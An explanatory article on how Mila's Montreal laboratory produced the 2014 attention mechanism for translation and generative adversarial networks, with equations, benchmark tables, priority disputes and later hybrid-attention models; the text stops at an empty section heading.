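# Attention, GANs and the Deep Learning textbook: Mila's contributions to deep learning

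## The Montreal group and the neural networks of 2014

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montreal, grew out of Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal. Between 2014 and 2016, members of that laboratory produced three works that much of present-day AI builds on. Attention (2014) lets a translation network draw on every word of the source sentence and weight those words differently for each word it produces. A generative adversarial network, or GAN (2014), learns to make images through a contest between two networks. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville, is a textbook on deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers.

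Each of the 2014 inventions addressed a specific problem. Translation networks of the time compressed every sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. Boltzmann machines, a family of neural image generators that the laboratory had worked on for years, required slow random sampling and sums too large to compute exactly.

### The laboratory and its software

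Yoshua Bengio took a doctorate at McGill University in 1991, held research posts at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and joined the Université de Montréal in September 1993, according to *Main titles and distinctions* on his website. The laboratory that became Mila dates from the same year. According to Mila's December 2018 notice on how to spell its name, the laboratory began as LISA (Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs), was briefly called MILA (Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms), and has had the full name Mila – Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute since 2017.

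The notice doesn't give the year of the change from LISA to MILA. The change had happened by July 2015, when the Centre de recherches mathématiques, a mathematics institute at the same university, announced in *MILA* (2015) that MILA had become one of its laboratories. The attention paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, links to code in an account under LISA's name. So attention and GANs probably came from LISA, and the textbook from MILA.

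Mila's pages also give different dates for its legal status. The spelling notice dates its incorporation to 2017, and the About page dates its non-profit status to 2018; both can be true. The larger change in 2017 was Mila's expansion, when McGill joined as a partner, with Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal in close collaboration. Mila had 35 professors when it opened new premises in January 2019, according to its press release (Mila, 2019), and its community now numbers over 1,400 people. The 2014 papers, by contrast, came from one professor's laboratory and its visitors.

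Dzmitry Bahdanau, first author of the attention paper, was visiting from Jacobs University Bremen in Germany. Kyunghyun Cho, at the Université de Montréal, was first author of the two translation papers that preceded it. Goodfellow had already handed in his doctoral thesis and was working on the textbook when he thought of GANs, as he recalled in an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. Courville co-wrote both the GAN paper and the textbook. Jean Pouget-Abadie, visiting from the École Polytechnique in France, worked on long-sentence translation and GANs within the same few months.

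They also shared the software Theano, which the laboratory had developed since 2008. A researcher wrote a formula in Python, and Theano worked out its derivatives and compiled it into fast code for an ordinary processor or a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that made large networks practical to train. In *Theano*, Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) describe a special loop operation for sequences whose length is not known in advance, and put the number of active contributors at around 250. The group was spreading out by then, and the author list places Cho also at New York University and Goodfellow also at OpenAI. Goodfellow told Bauman that he and his co-authors could not have completed the GAN paper without a Theano feature that Frédéric Bastien, a laboratory employee, rushed to finish. MILA ended development with version 1.0.0, which Bocco released in November 2017 (*Announcing Theano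 1.0.0*).

### Networks, gradients and memory

A neural network is a function built from layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple curved or kinked function. Without that function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on a set of examples, which a formula measures as how far the output is from the right answer.

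Backpropagation finds how to change a neural network's weights to reduce its error. If the error is C = f(g(x)), the chain rule of calculus gives its derivative as f′(g(x)) · g′(x). Backpropagation applies this rule backwards from the error, one layer at a time, and reuses each intermediate product. One backward pass therefore computes how a small change in any of millions of weights would change the error. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The method requires a usable derivative at every operation.

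Ordinary networks take inputs of a fixed size, but sentences vary in length. A recurrent network (RNN) takes in one word at a time and carries forward a summary, the hidden state h. At step t it computes hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current word as a vector, using the same weights at every step. Long sequences are hard to learn from because backpropagation multiplies the derivative by another factor for each step it goes back. If each factor is 0.9, about half a percent of the derivative is left after fifty words.

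The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that dates from 1997, reduces this loss with a memory cell and gates. Gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. The new content of the cell is

cₜ = Fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + Iₜ · nₜ

where F is the forget gate, I the input gate and n the candidate for new content. If F stays at 1 and I at 0, the cell keeps its value indefinitely, as the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains in *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)*. The Montreal group used a simpler unit of its own with two gates. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, report that they got no meaningful results from a common recurrent unit without gates.

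To choose a word, a network first computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities are always positive and sum to one. They vary smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can pass gradients through the softmax.

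### Translation through a single vector

In early 2014 the standard translation systems were phrase-based. Such a system collected short phrases and their translations, with probabilities, from millions of sentence pairs. Given a new sentence, it tried many ways of cutting it into phrases, translating them and putting them in order, and it kept the version with the highest score. The score was a weighted sum of features, including the phrase probabilities and a language model's estimate of how natural the output was. Engineers tuned the weights to maximize BLEU.

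BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. It measures the share of the machine's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is too short. A translation with the right words in the wrong order scores well on single words but badly on runs of four. A good translation in different words also loses points, so BLEU is only a rough guide to quality. Scores also depend on the software used to compute them. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) got 37.0 for a rival system's output that the official results page listed at 35.8, so differences of a point between papers mean little.

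The neural alternative was the encoder–decoder. An encoder network processes the source sentence, and its final hidden state becomes a vector c that must represent the whole sentence. A decoder network then produces the translation word by word. It computes each new hidden state from the previous state, the last word it produced and c. A softmax then gives the probabilities for the next word. Both networks are trained together to raise the probability of the correct translations.

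Researchers outside Montreal also worked on this. Sutskever and colleagues, at Google, credit Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom with being the first to map a whole sentence to a vector, and Bahdanau and colleagues also cite 1997 work by Forcada and Ñeco. Cho's group at first used its encoder–decoder only to supply one more feature to Moses, a phrase-based translation system. On a standard English-to-French test of news sentences, this raised the BLEU score from 33.30 to 33.87.

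Used on its own, the network did far worse. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, trained one with 1,000 hidden units on sentences of up to 30 words and compared it with Moses:

| Test sentences | Encoder–decoder (BLEU) | Moses (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.92 | 33.30 |
| All lengths, no unknown words | 23.45 | 35.63 |
| 10–20 words | 20.99 | 32.00 |
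| 10–20 words, no unknown words | 27.03 | 35.40 |

The network's one clear advantage was that it needed only 500 megabytes of memory, while phrase-based systems often needed tens of gigabytes. When it failed on long sentences, it often produced fluent French about something else. For example, it translated a sentence about licensed marijuana shops near schools and playgrounds as one about children's rights and a blood-collection business. Cho and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that a fixed-length vector has too little room for a long, complicated sentence, so the network drops some of the content to keep the rest.

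The table alone does not prove that. Unknown words account for a good part of the gap, since the network's vocabulary had only 30,000 words in each language. Its training sentences were also no longer than 30 words. When Bahdanau and colleagues trained the same kind of network on sentences of up to 50 words, its score rose from 13.93 to 17.82 with no change to the vector.

*Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014) describes a stopgap, a program that cut each sentence into pieces the network could translate with confidence, translated them separately and joined the results. It measured confidence by combining the probability of the translation given the source with the probability of the source given the translation, which came from a second network trained in the reverse direction. BLEU rose from 13.92 to 20.86.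 Even cutting at random places helped, which is good evidence that length itself was a problem. But the pieces stayed in their original order, which suits English and French better than many other pairs, and joining them damaged fluency and punctuation.

The best evidence that the fixed vector was not a hard limit came from Google. Sutskever and colleagues kept the single vector but used four-layer LSTMs, with 8,000 numbers to represent a sentence and 384 million weights. They also fed in the source sentence backwards. That change alone raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6, and the network had little trouble with long sentences. Reversal puts the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation, which gives backpropagation a short link from which to start learning. Since this helped without enlarging the vector, some of the trouble with long sentences must have come from training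 rather than storage. Five such networks together reached 34.81, ahead of Moses, after about ten days of training per network on a machine with eight GPUs. The Montreal group, by contrast, replaced the single vector with attention.

### Images from Boltzmann machines

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples and produces new samples from it. A model trained on many photographs of faces, for instance, should produce new faces of the same kind. Goodfellow told Bauman that the laboratory had long treated such models mainly as a way to prepare networks for recognition tasks, and that by 2014 this preparation had proved unnecessary. The group still had years of experience with generative models.

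Much of that experience was with Boltzmann machines. These consist of units that are either on (1) or off (0), some of which stand for pixels while others are hidden. Every state x of the whole machine has an energy E(x), which depends on the weights between units that are on together. The probability of a state is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

so low energy means high probability. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible states, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. That sum is the trouble, because n units have 2ⁿ states. For the pixels of one small black-and-white image of 28 by 28, this is about 10²³⁶ terms. Osogami (2017), in *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models*, describes the gradient for training as mathematically beautiful and in general intractable.

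To make the training images more probable, each weight should change in proportion to how often its two units are on together when the machine is given real images minus how often they are on together when it runs freely. The second quantity is an average over the model's own distribution, so computing it exactly again requires the intractable sum. Researchers estimate it with Gibbs sampling, one of the methods Grosse recommends in *CSC321 Lecture 19* for making the computation practical. The program picks a unit, calculates its probability of being on given all the others, sets it at random according to that probability and moves to the next. After enough rounds, the states are approximately samples from the model. The procedure is a Markov chain because each state depends only on the one before.

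The weak point is knowing how many rounds are enough. A model of handwritten digits has separate regions of high probability (modes), such as one for ones and another for eights, with improbable smudges between them. A chain that changes only a few units at a time can stay in one region for a very long time. Bengio, Thibodeau-Laufer and colleagues (2013), in *Deep Generative Stochastic Networks Trainable by Backprop*, point out that this problem gets worse as training succeeds, because a better model has sharper and better separated modes. Deep Boltzmann machines, which have several hidden layers, are harder still because the states of their hidden units can only be estimated, even with a real image in place. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) lists these machines among the models that need two kinds of approximation at once.

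Recognition networks had none of these problems. They learned by plain backpropagation from labelled examples and had progressed rapidly since 2012. Goodfellow recalled a long struggle to get Boltzmann machines to produce even recognizable handwritten digits.

Bengio and colleagues had already solved part of the problem. They added noise to an image and trained a network to restore it, which backpropagation does well, and then generated new images by alternating the two steps many times. This avoided the partition function, but generation still needed a chain. Diffusion models, a later family of image generators, also make images by removing noise over many steps. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) set out to avoid chains in both training and generation. Their paper cites two other recent methods that also trained a generator by backpropagation,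 auto-encoding variational Bayes and stochastic backpropagation.

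## Attention: building it into a translation network, and what followed

The translation network that Bahdanau and colleagues built in 2014 still has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder keeps a separate vector for every source word. Before producing each word, the decoder takes a weighted average of those vectors, computing new weights each time. If it always used the encoder's last forward state instead, the design would reduce to the older encoder–decoder.

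### One step of the 2014 design

The encoder consists of two recurrent networks with 1,000 hidden units each. One processes the sentence from left to right, the other from right to left. For each source word j, the encoder concatenates their hidden states into a vector hⱼ of 2,000 numbers. This vector reflects the words on both sides of word j, but mostly the nearby ones, because recurrent networks retain recent input best.

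To produce word i of the translation, the decoder starts from its previous hidden state sᵢ₋₁ and goes through four steps:

1. A small network scores every source word: eᵢⱼ = v · tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ). W and U are matrices of weights, v is a vector of weights, and tanh is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ.
3. The weighted sum cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ becomes the context for this word.
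4. The decoder computes its new state sᵢ and the probabilities for word i as in the older design, but with cᵢ in place of the fixed vector c.

If the three words of a source sentence have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With word vectors of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the context vector is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335). It is closest to the first word's vector, but all three words contribute to it.

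Nobody labels which French word belongs to which English one. The scoring network learns this along with the rest of the model, by backpropagation from translation errors, which only works because the weights are soft. If the decoder picked the single word with the highest score, a tiny change in any score would almost always leave the choice the same, so the derivative would be zero and backpropagation couldn't adjust the scores. With softmax, raising the score of word k moves the context towards that word's vector at the rate αₖ(hₖ − c). For the first word in the example, this is 0.665 × (0.245, −0.335), or about (0.163, −0.223). If a context further in that direction makes the correct French word more probable, training raises the score. In comments for *What Is the Attention Mechanism*, an article in the AI newsletter Turing Post, Bengio described the weights as a budget that the network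 can split across all locations. After training, most of the budget goes to one or two locations.

The product U hⱼ does not depend on i, so the program can compute it once per sentence and reuse it for every output word. The vector v starts as all zeros, which makes every score zero and every weight equal. The network therefore begins with a plain average of the source words and learns unequal weights during training.

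### The English–French test

Bahdanau and colleagues trained on 348 million words of parallel text and tested on 3,003 news sentences. They trained each network twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, for about five days each time. They then kept training one attention network until it stopped improving, which took about ten and a half days in all.

| System | All sentences (BLEU) | No unknown words (BLEU) |
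|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Encoder–decoder, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The fair comparison is 26.75 with attention against 17.82 without it, since the encoder–decoder was not given the longer training. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because the new network's two-way encoder also has a second recurrent network. That adds about 4.9 million weights, more than the 3 million in the scoring network. The paper has no test of an encoder–decoder with a two-way encoder and no attention, which would have separated the two effects.

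Attention still probably accounts for most of the gain. The encoder–decoder's score fell steeply as sentences grew longer, while the attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words did as well on sentences of 50 words or more as on shorter ones. The attention network trained only on short sentences also beat the encoder–decoder trained on longer ones. Attention made each training step slower, so the 50-word attention network completed only 288,000 steps in the time the encoder–decoder took for 600,000, but it performed better despite seeing less than half as many examples.

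On sentences without unknown words, a condition that favoured the network, it scored 36.15 to Moses's 35.63, a lead too small to rank the two systems. On all sentences, Moses was almost five points ahead, though it also had the advantage of another 418 million words of monolingual text. The result was still strong for a single network in the first year of this kind of translation.

The weights also show which source words the network used. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put most weight on "Area" first and then moved back one word at a time. For "the man", it spread its weight over both words, since the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows. A long sentence about doctors' admitting privileges shows the gain in accuracy. The encoder–decoder began well but ended by turning the doctor's status as a health care worker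 at a hospital into his "state of health". The attention network translated the whole sentence correctly.

### Who had the idea

Bahdanau described how he arrived at attention in an email that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, published in December 2024. Bahdanau came to the laboratory as an intern and doubted that a vector could represent a whole sequence of words. His first plan, which drew on a speech-recognition design by Alex Graves, was to move two cursors, one through the source and one through the translation, but it was too complicated to finish during the internship. A simpler version, in which the cursors moved in step, worked but seemed inelegant. Then he remembered the translation exercises in his school English lessons, when he had looked back and forth between the two texts. He expressed the search for a position in the source as a softmax followed by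 a weighted average, and it worked on the first try. The group hurried to publish because it knew that Google's team, whose network ran on eight GPUs while Bahdanau's ran on one, was somewhat ahead.

Bahdanau called the design RNNSearch. Bengio added the word "attention" late in the writing. Bahdanau remembered it as an addition to the conclusion, but Turing Post checked and found the word in a single passage about the decoder. The word was already in use. Bengio pointed to 2010 work by Hugo Larochelle and Geoffrey Hinton on networks that attend to parts of an image, and to a much older literature in psychology and neuroscience.

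The mechanism has a closer precedent in Graves's 2013 work on handwriting, which Bahdanau and colleagues cite. His network wrote out a given text as pen strokes, and at each moment it weighted the characters with bell-shaped curves whose position and width it computed. This was already a soft, learned weighting, but the curves could only move forward through the text. That suits handwriting but not translation, where the order of words changes. The Montreal design removed this restriction by scoring each word on its content.

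Two other groups published similar ideas within weeks of the attention paper. Graves and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Neural Turing Machines, and Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook introduced Memory Networks. Both connect a neural network to a store of vectors it can read from. Bahdanau says the Montreal group had the idea independently of both, and the order of publication is consistent with this.

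Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks, makes the oldest claim. In 1991 he described a network that changes the weights of a second network while a sequence is coming in. At each step j it produces two vectors, aⱼ and bⱼ, and adds their product bⱼaⱼᵀ to a weight matrix M. Applying M to a later input q gives

Mq = Σⱼ (aⱼ · q) bⱼ

which is a weighted sum of stored vectors with weights computed from the data. The main difference from the 2014 layer is the missing softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one. A 2021 paper established that these "fast weights" are equivalent to a variant called linear attention. On the mathematics, then, Schmidhuber has a good case. On influence he has a weak one: Turing Post found no evidence that his work affected the Montreal group, and judged that he had not made the idea work in practice.

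Bahdanau thinks attention was bound to come once GPUs were fast enough. He is probably right, and the wait would have been short, given one forerunner in 2013 and two closely related pieces of work in the autumn of 2014. The Montreal group was the first to put a general form of it into a working translation system.

### From a layer to a whole network

Bahdanau admits he did not foresee that attention would become the core operation of a network. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the Transformer. When Bahdanau read it, he told his labmates that "RNNs are dead".

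The Transformer keeps the weighted average with softmax weights and removes the recurrent networks around it. In the 2014 layer, the decoder's state determines what to search for, and each hⱼ serves both for scoring and as the content that goes into the average. The Transformer gives these roles separate vectors, which it computes from each token (a word or piece of a word) with three matrices of weights. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, explains them as follows: the query represents what a token is looking for, the key is what it offers for matching, and the value is the information that enters the average. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

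A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), Z = AV

where d is the length of a key, each row of A holds one token's weights, and each row of Z is that token's new vector. A simple product of query and key replaces the small scoring network of 2014. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors.

The other large change is that the Transformer also applies attention within a single sequence, so that each token receives information from the others, and repeats this over many layers. In 2014, attention ran from the translation to the source sentence. Each Transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices, so one head can draw on neighbouring words while another draws on distant ones. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so the network also needs information about each token's position. Language models that write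 text from left to right also block attention to later tokens, since these include the ones the model is being trained to predict.

Removing recurrence allowed training to run in parallel, which mattered as much as any gain in quality. A recurrent network must finish word 99 before it can start on word 100. In training, the whole text is known in advance, so a Transformer can process every position at once in a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do best. It still generates new text one token at a time.

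### How much the Transformer gained

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers with LSTMs by training small networks, of 1.6 to 29 million weights, to predict the next token of web text. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less computation a new method needs to match an old one. From each network's error, they subtracted their estimate of the part no network could remove. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

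The advantage grows because the Transformer's remaining error falls faster with computation C, roughly as C^−0.093, compared with C^−0.067 for the LSTM. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles the Transformer's lead. Extrapolating to the computation typical of 2017, well beyond what Gundlach and colleagues ran, gives a lead of about 77 times.

That last figure is uncertain, since extrapolating that far turns a small error in the exponents into a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that all the advances they studied up to 2023 together increased efficiency 3,360 times. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

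An earlier estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is much lower at 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. It comes from a statistical model fitted to the published results of 230 language models, 103 of them Transformers. Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer lowers error by the same proportion at every size, so their model could not detect a difference in exponents. They also cite a figure of 61 times from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared a Transformer with a 2014 translation network on the same English–French task that the Montreal group had used. The controlled experiments are the better evidence for small networks. For large networks, a gain of tens of times is plausible, but nobody has measured it directly.

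These numbers don't measure the value of the 2014 attention layer. Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM without attention to a Transformer that included refinements from after 2017. When they removed four of those refinements, the exponent hardly changed (−0.089), so the growing lead comes from the basic design, which includes parallel heads and the ordinary layers in between as well as self-attention. They did not train an LSTM with attention, which would be the right comparison for Bahdanau's contribution. Their texts were also only 128 tokens long, and Ho and colleagues point out that longer texts may favour Transformers more.

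### The cost, and the hybrids of 2026

Bahdanau and colleagues noted in 2014 that having to score every source word for every word the network produces is a drawback. They did not think it severe for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might limit other uses. When attention is applied within a single sequence, the number of scores grows with the square of the length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 100,000 has ten billion. When generating text, a Transformer must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory and go through them again for each new token.

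Developers have reduced the memory and computation attention needs in several ways. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Sliding-window attention restricts each token to a fixed number of recent ones. Sparse attention selects a limited set of earlier tokens, in some designs with a small learned scoring step, and attends only to those. Linear attention goes furthest, replacing the list of earlier tokens with a matrix of fixed size, much as Schmidhuber's fast weights did. Raschka describes one widely used version, Gated DeltaNet, as a fast-weight update with gates that control what the matrix keeps.

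Like the single vector in the old encoder–decoder, a fixed-size matrix cannot hold every detail of a long text. Many recent models are therefore hybrids, in which most layers use less computation and a minority use full attention for exact recall. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have one full-attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) examined IBM's Granite 4.0 models, which have only four full-attention layers out of 40.

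Zeng and colleagues gave such models eight pairs of words, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the partner of one word. The full-attention layers did the lookup, but they depended on the linear layers to determine what to look for. Removing the earliest linear layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less, even with every full-attention layer still in place. In a Qwen3.5 model, Zeng and colleagues also copied the output of the linear layers just before the lookup from one prompt into another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases.

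Long texts still slow hybrids down, though less than they slow models that use full attention in every layer. The developers of Ling 2.5, a hybrid with about a trillion weights, report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2, a model of similar size, on texts of 32,000 tokens. Raschka points out in *hybrid attention* that this compares two complete systems and does not isolate the change in attention. In *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) report that the remaining full-attention layers still take up most of the time per token on long texts. They restricted many of these layers to recent tokens, the opening of the text and a selection of the most relevant passages, which made two of the Qwen3.5 models about 2.2 times faster at 256,000 tokens. Average accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unmodified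 models' in tests on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, but the method slowed the models down on short texts.

The shift to hybrids is recent. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 publicly documented model releases. They found no hybrids among six releases from 2022 and 2023, nine among 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 from 2026 up to 22 September. Their broad definition includes models that only mix full attention with sliding windows. All 11 leading open-weight models they compared still have some way to retrieve individual earlier tokens.

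Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 released designs. Of these, 65 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, and only three use the classic multi-head form from 2017. Recurrent or linear layers appear in 22, and 21 of those also have attention layers. The only design without attention is xLSTM 7B, a descendant of the LSTM.

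## Generative adversarial networks: training one network against another

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks with opposite training goals. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, real or generated, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, who push each other to improve until the fakes are indistinguishable from real money. After training, the generator makes an image in a single pass, without the long random sampling that a Boltzmann machine requires.

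### An argument at a leaving party

Goodfellow told Bauman that the idea came out of a disagreement in a Montreal bar, at a leaving party for Goodfellow and his labmate Razvan Pascanu. It was about two weeks before the deadline for NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Some fellow students wanted to train an image generator by comparing statistics of its output with those of real photographs: the average brightness, then the correlation between every two pixels, then the product of every three. Goodfellow objected that a GPU could not hold that many triplets. An image of only 1,000 pixels has about 166 million of them. He suggested that a second network should learn a thousand or so features to compare. The students replied that training one network was hard enough without training another inside its training loop.

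Goodfellow tried it that night. He used a recognition network from an earlier paper as the discriminator and reversed a copy of it to make the generator. The main new piece of code flipped the discriminator's learning signal and passed it back to the generator. The first run produced handwritten digits within two minutes. Goodfellow calls this luck, since a new network often needs dozens of trial settings before it produces reasonable results. He emailed the samples to the laboratory, and he and seven co-authors wrote the paper in two weeks.

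### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of real images x from the training set and an equal number of random vectors z. The generator G turns each z into an image G(z).
2. Run the discriminator D on all the images to get a probability for each.
3. Adjust the discriminator's weights slightly to raise the average of log D(x) over the real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over the generated ones.
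4. Draw new random vectors and adjust the generator's weights slightly to lower the average of log(1 − D(G(z))).

In step 4, backpropagation runs from the discriminator's output through the pixels of the generated image and into the generator. The discriminator's weights stay fixed during this step. The derivatives show how each pixel should change for the discriminator to rate the image as more real. The generator never receives a real image, so all its information about the data comes through the discriminator. The method also needs outputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixel brightness. The original design couldn't generate text because a choice between two words can't change in this way.

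Both updates use the same formula, the value function

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and random vectors in the second, and log is the natural logarithm. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's lower it. The algorithm allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the cheapest option.

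### The best discriminator and the −log 4 minimum

Suppose the generator stays fixed and produces image x with probability p_g(x), while the real data contain it with probability p_data(x). That image contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting it to zero gives the best discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

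For example, suppose there are only two possible images. The real data contain them in proportions of 0.8 and 0.2, and the generator produces them in proportions of 0.2 and 0.8. The best discriminator gives the first image a 0.8 probability of being real and the second 0.2. V is then 2 × (0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = −1.001. If the generator matches the data, the best discriminator gives both images a probability of 0.5, and V falls to 2 × log 0.5 = −log 4, or −1.386. If the generator's images never overlap with the real ones, the discriminator can be right every time and V is 0.

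For any generator, V with the best discriminator equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator reaches the minimum only by reproducing the data distribution exactly.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this minimum, but under strong assumptions: both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and each update changes the distribution p_g directly. Real training adjusts the weights of a finite network and gives the discriminator one small step per round. V is convex (bowl-shaped) in p_g but not in the weights, so small downhill steps are no longer guaranteed to reach the minimum. A conference reviewer wrote that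 the result "says nothing about realistic situations". Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the proof was meant to show that the criterion was sensible, and they conceded in the published version that for real networks "the proofs do not apply".

The generator's loss also has the more immediate problem that the generator learns most slowly when its images are worst. Early in training they are obvious fakes, so D(G(z)) is close to zero. The discriminator computes this probability by passing a raw score a through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−a), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, so at D = 0.01 the gradient has a size of only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximizing log D(G(z)) instead, whose derivative is 1 − D, or 0.99 in this case, which is 99 times as large. Both versions push D(G(z)) upwards and share the same equilibrium,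 but with the second the two networks no longer have exactly opposite objectives, so the −log 4 analysis does not describe the method people use.

### The 2014 results

A GAN can produce samples but cannot calculate how probable it makes a given image, which makes it hard to score. Goodfellow and colleagues placed a bell-shaped bump of probability around each generated sample and measured how much probability the bumps together gave to unseen test images. The scores are average log-likelihoods, so higher is better:

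| Model | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Faces (Toronto Face Database) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN came first on digits, ahead of the laboratory's own noise-removal method, which scored 214. On faces it came second, though the 53-point gap was no larger than the uncertainty. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the measure varies a good deal and works poorly for data with many dimensions, and they did not claim that their samples were better than existing ones. GANs were therefore among the better models of 2014, but the results are too uncertain to rank them. The stronger argument for GANs was how little work the method took. One reviewer still thought the paper might not be strong enough for NIPS,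 but the conference accepted it.

### Schmidhuber's claim

The same reviewer asked how GANs related to predictability minimization (PM), which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992. In PM, one network encodes data as a set of units, and a second network learns to predict each unit from the others. Training makes the first network's units hard to predict, and therefore independent. A GAN goes in the opposite direction, from independent random numbers to data, and the reviewer suggested calling GANs "inverse PM".

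The published paper lists three differences between GANs and predictability minimization. First, competition alone trains a GAN, while in predictability minimization it only supplements another task. Second, a GAN's discriminator takes the generator's whole output as its input, whereas the older method compares two single numbers. Third, a GAN is a minimax game, in which one network maximizes a value that the other minimizes, while predictability minimization minimizes an ordinary objective. Schmidhuber (2019) disputes the third difference because his encoder maximizes the same function that his predictor minimizes. He is right about that, but the other two differences remain valid.

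Schmidhuber has a better case in his 1990 work on artificial curiosity, in which one network produces outputs, another predicts their effects, and each minimizes what the other maximizes. He treats a GAN as the special case in which the effect is 1 if the output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. This captures the opposed objectives but omits the real images that a GAN's discriminator must also train on in practice. A predictor that learned only from generated images would soon label every image fake, leaving the generator no useful signal to learn from. Schmidhuber also dates GANs themselves to 2010–2014, crediting an earlier proposal by Olli Niemitalo.

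The European Commission's biography *Jürgen Schmidhuber* credits Schmidhuber with introducing the principles of GANs. That is fair if "principles" means two neural networks with opposed objectives. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into a practical way to generate images, and the later work on GANs built on their paper.

### Oscillation and mode collapse

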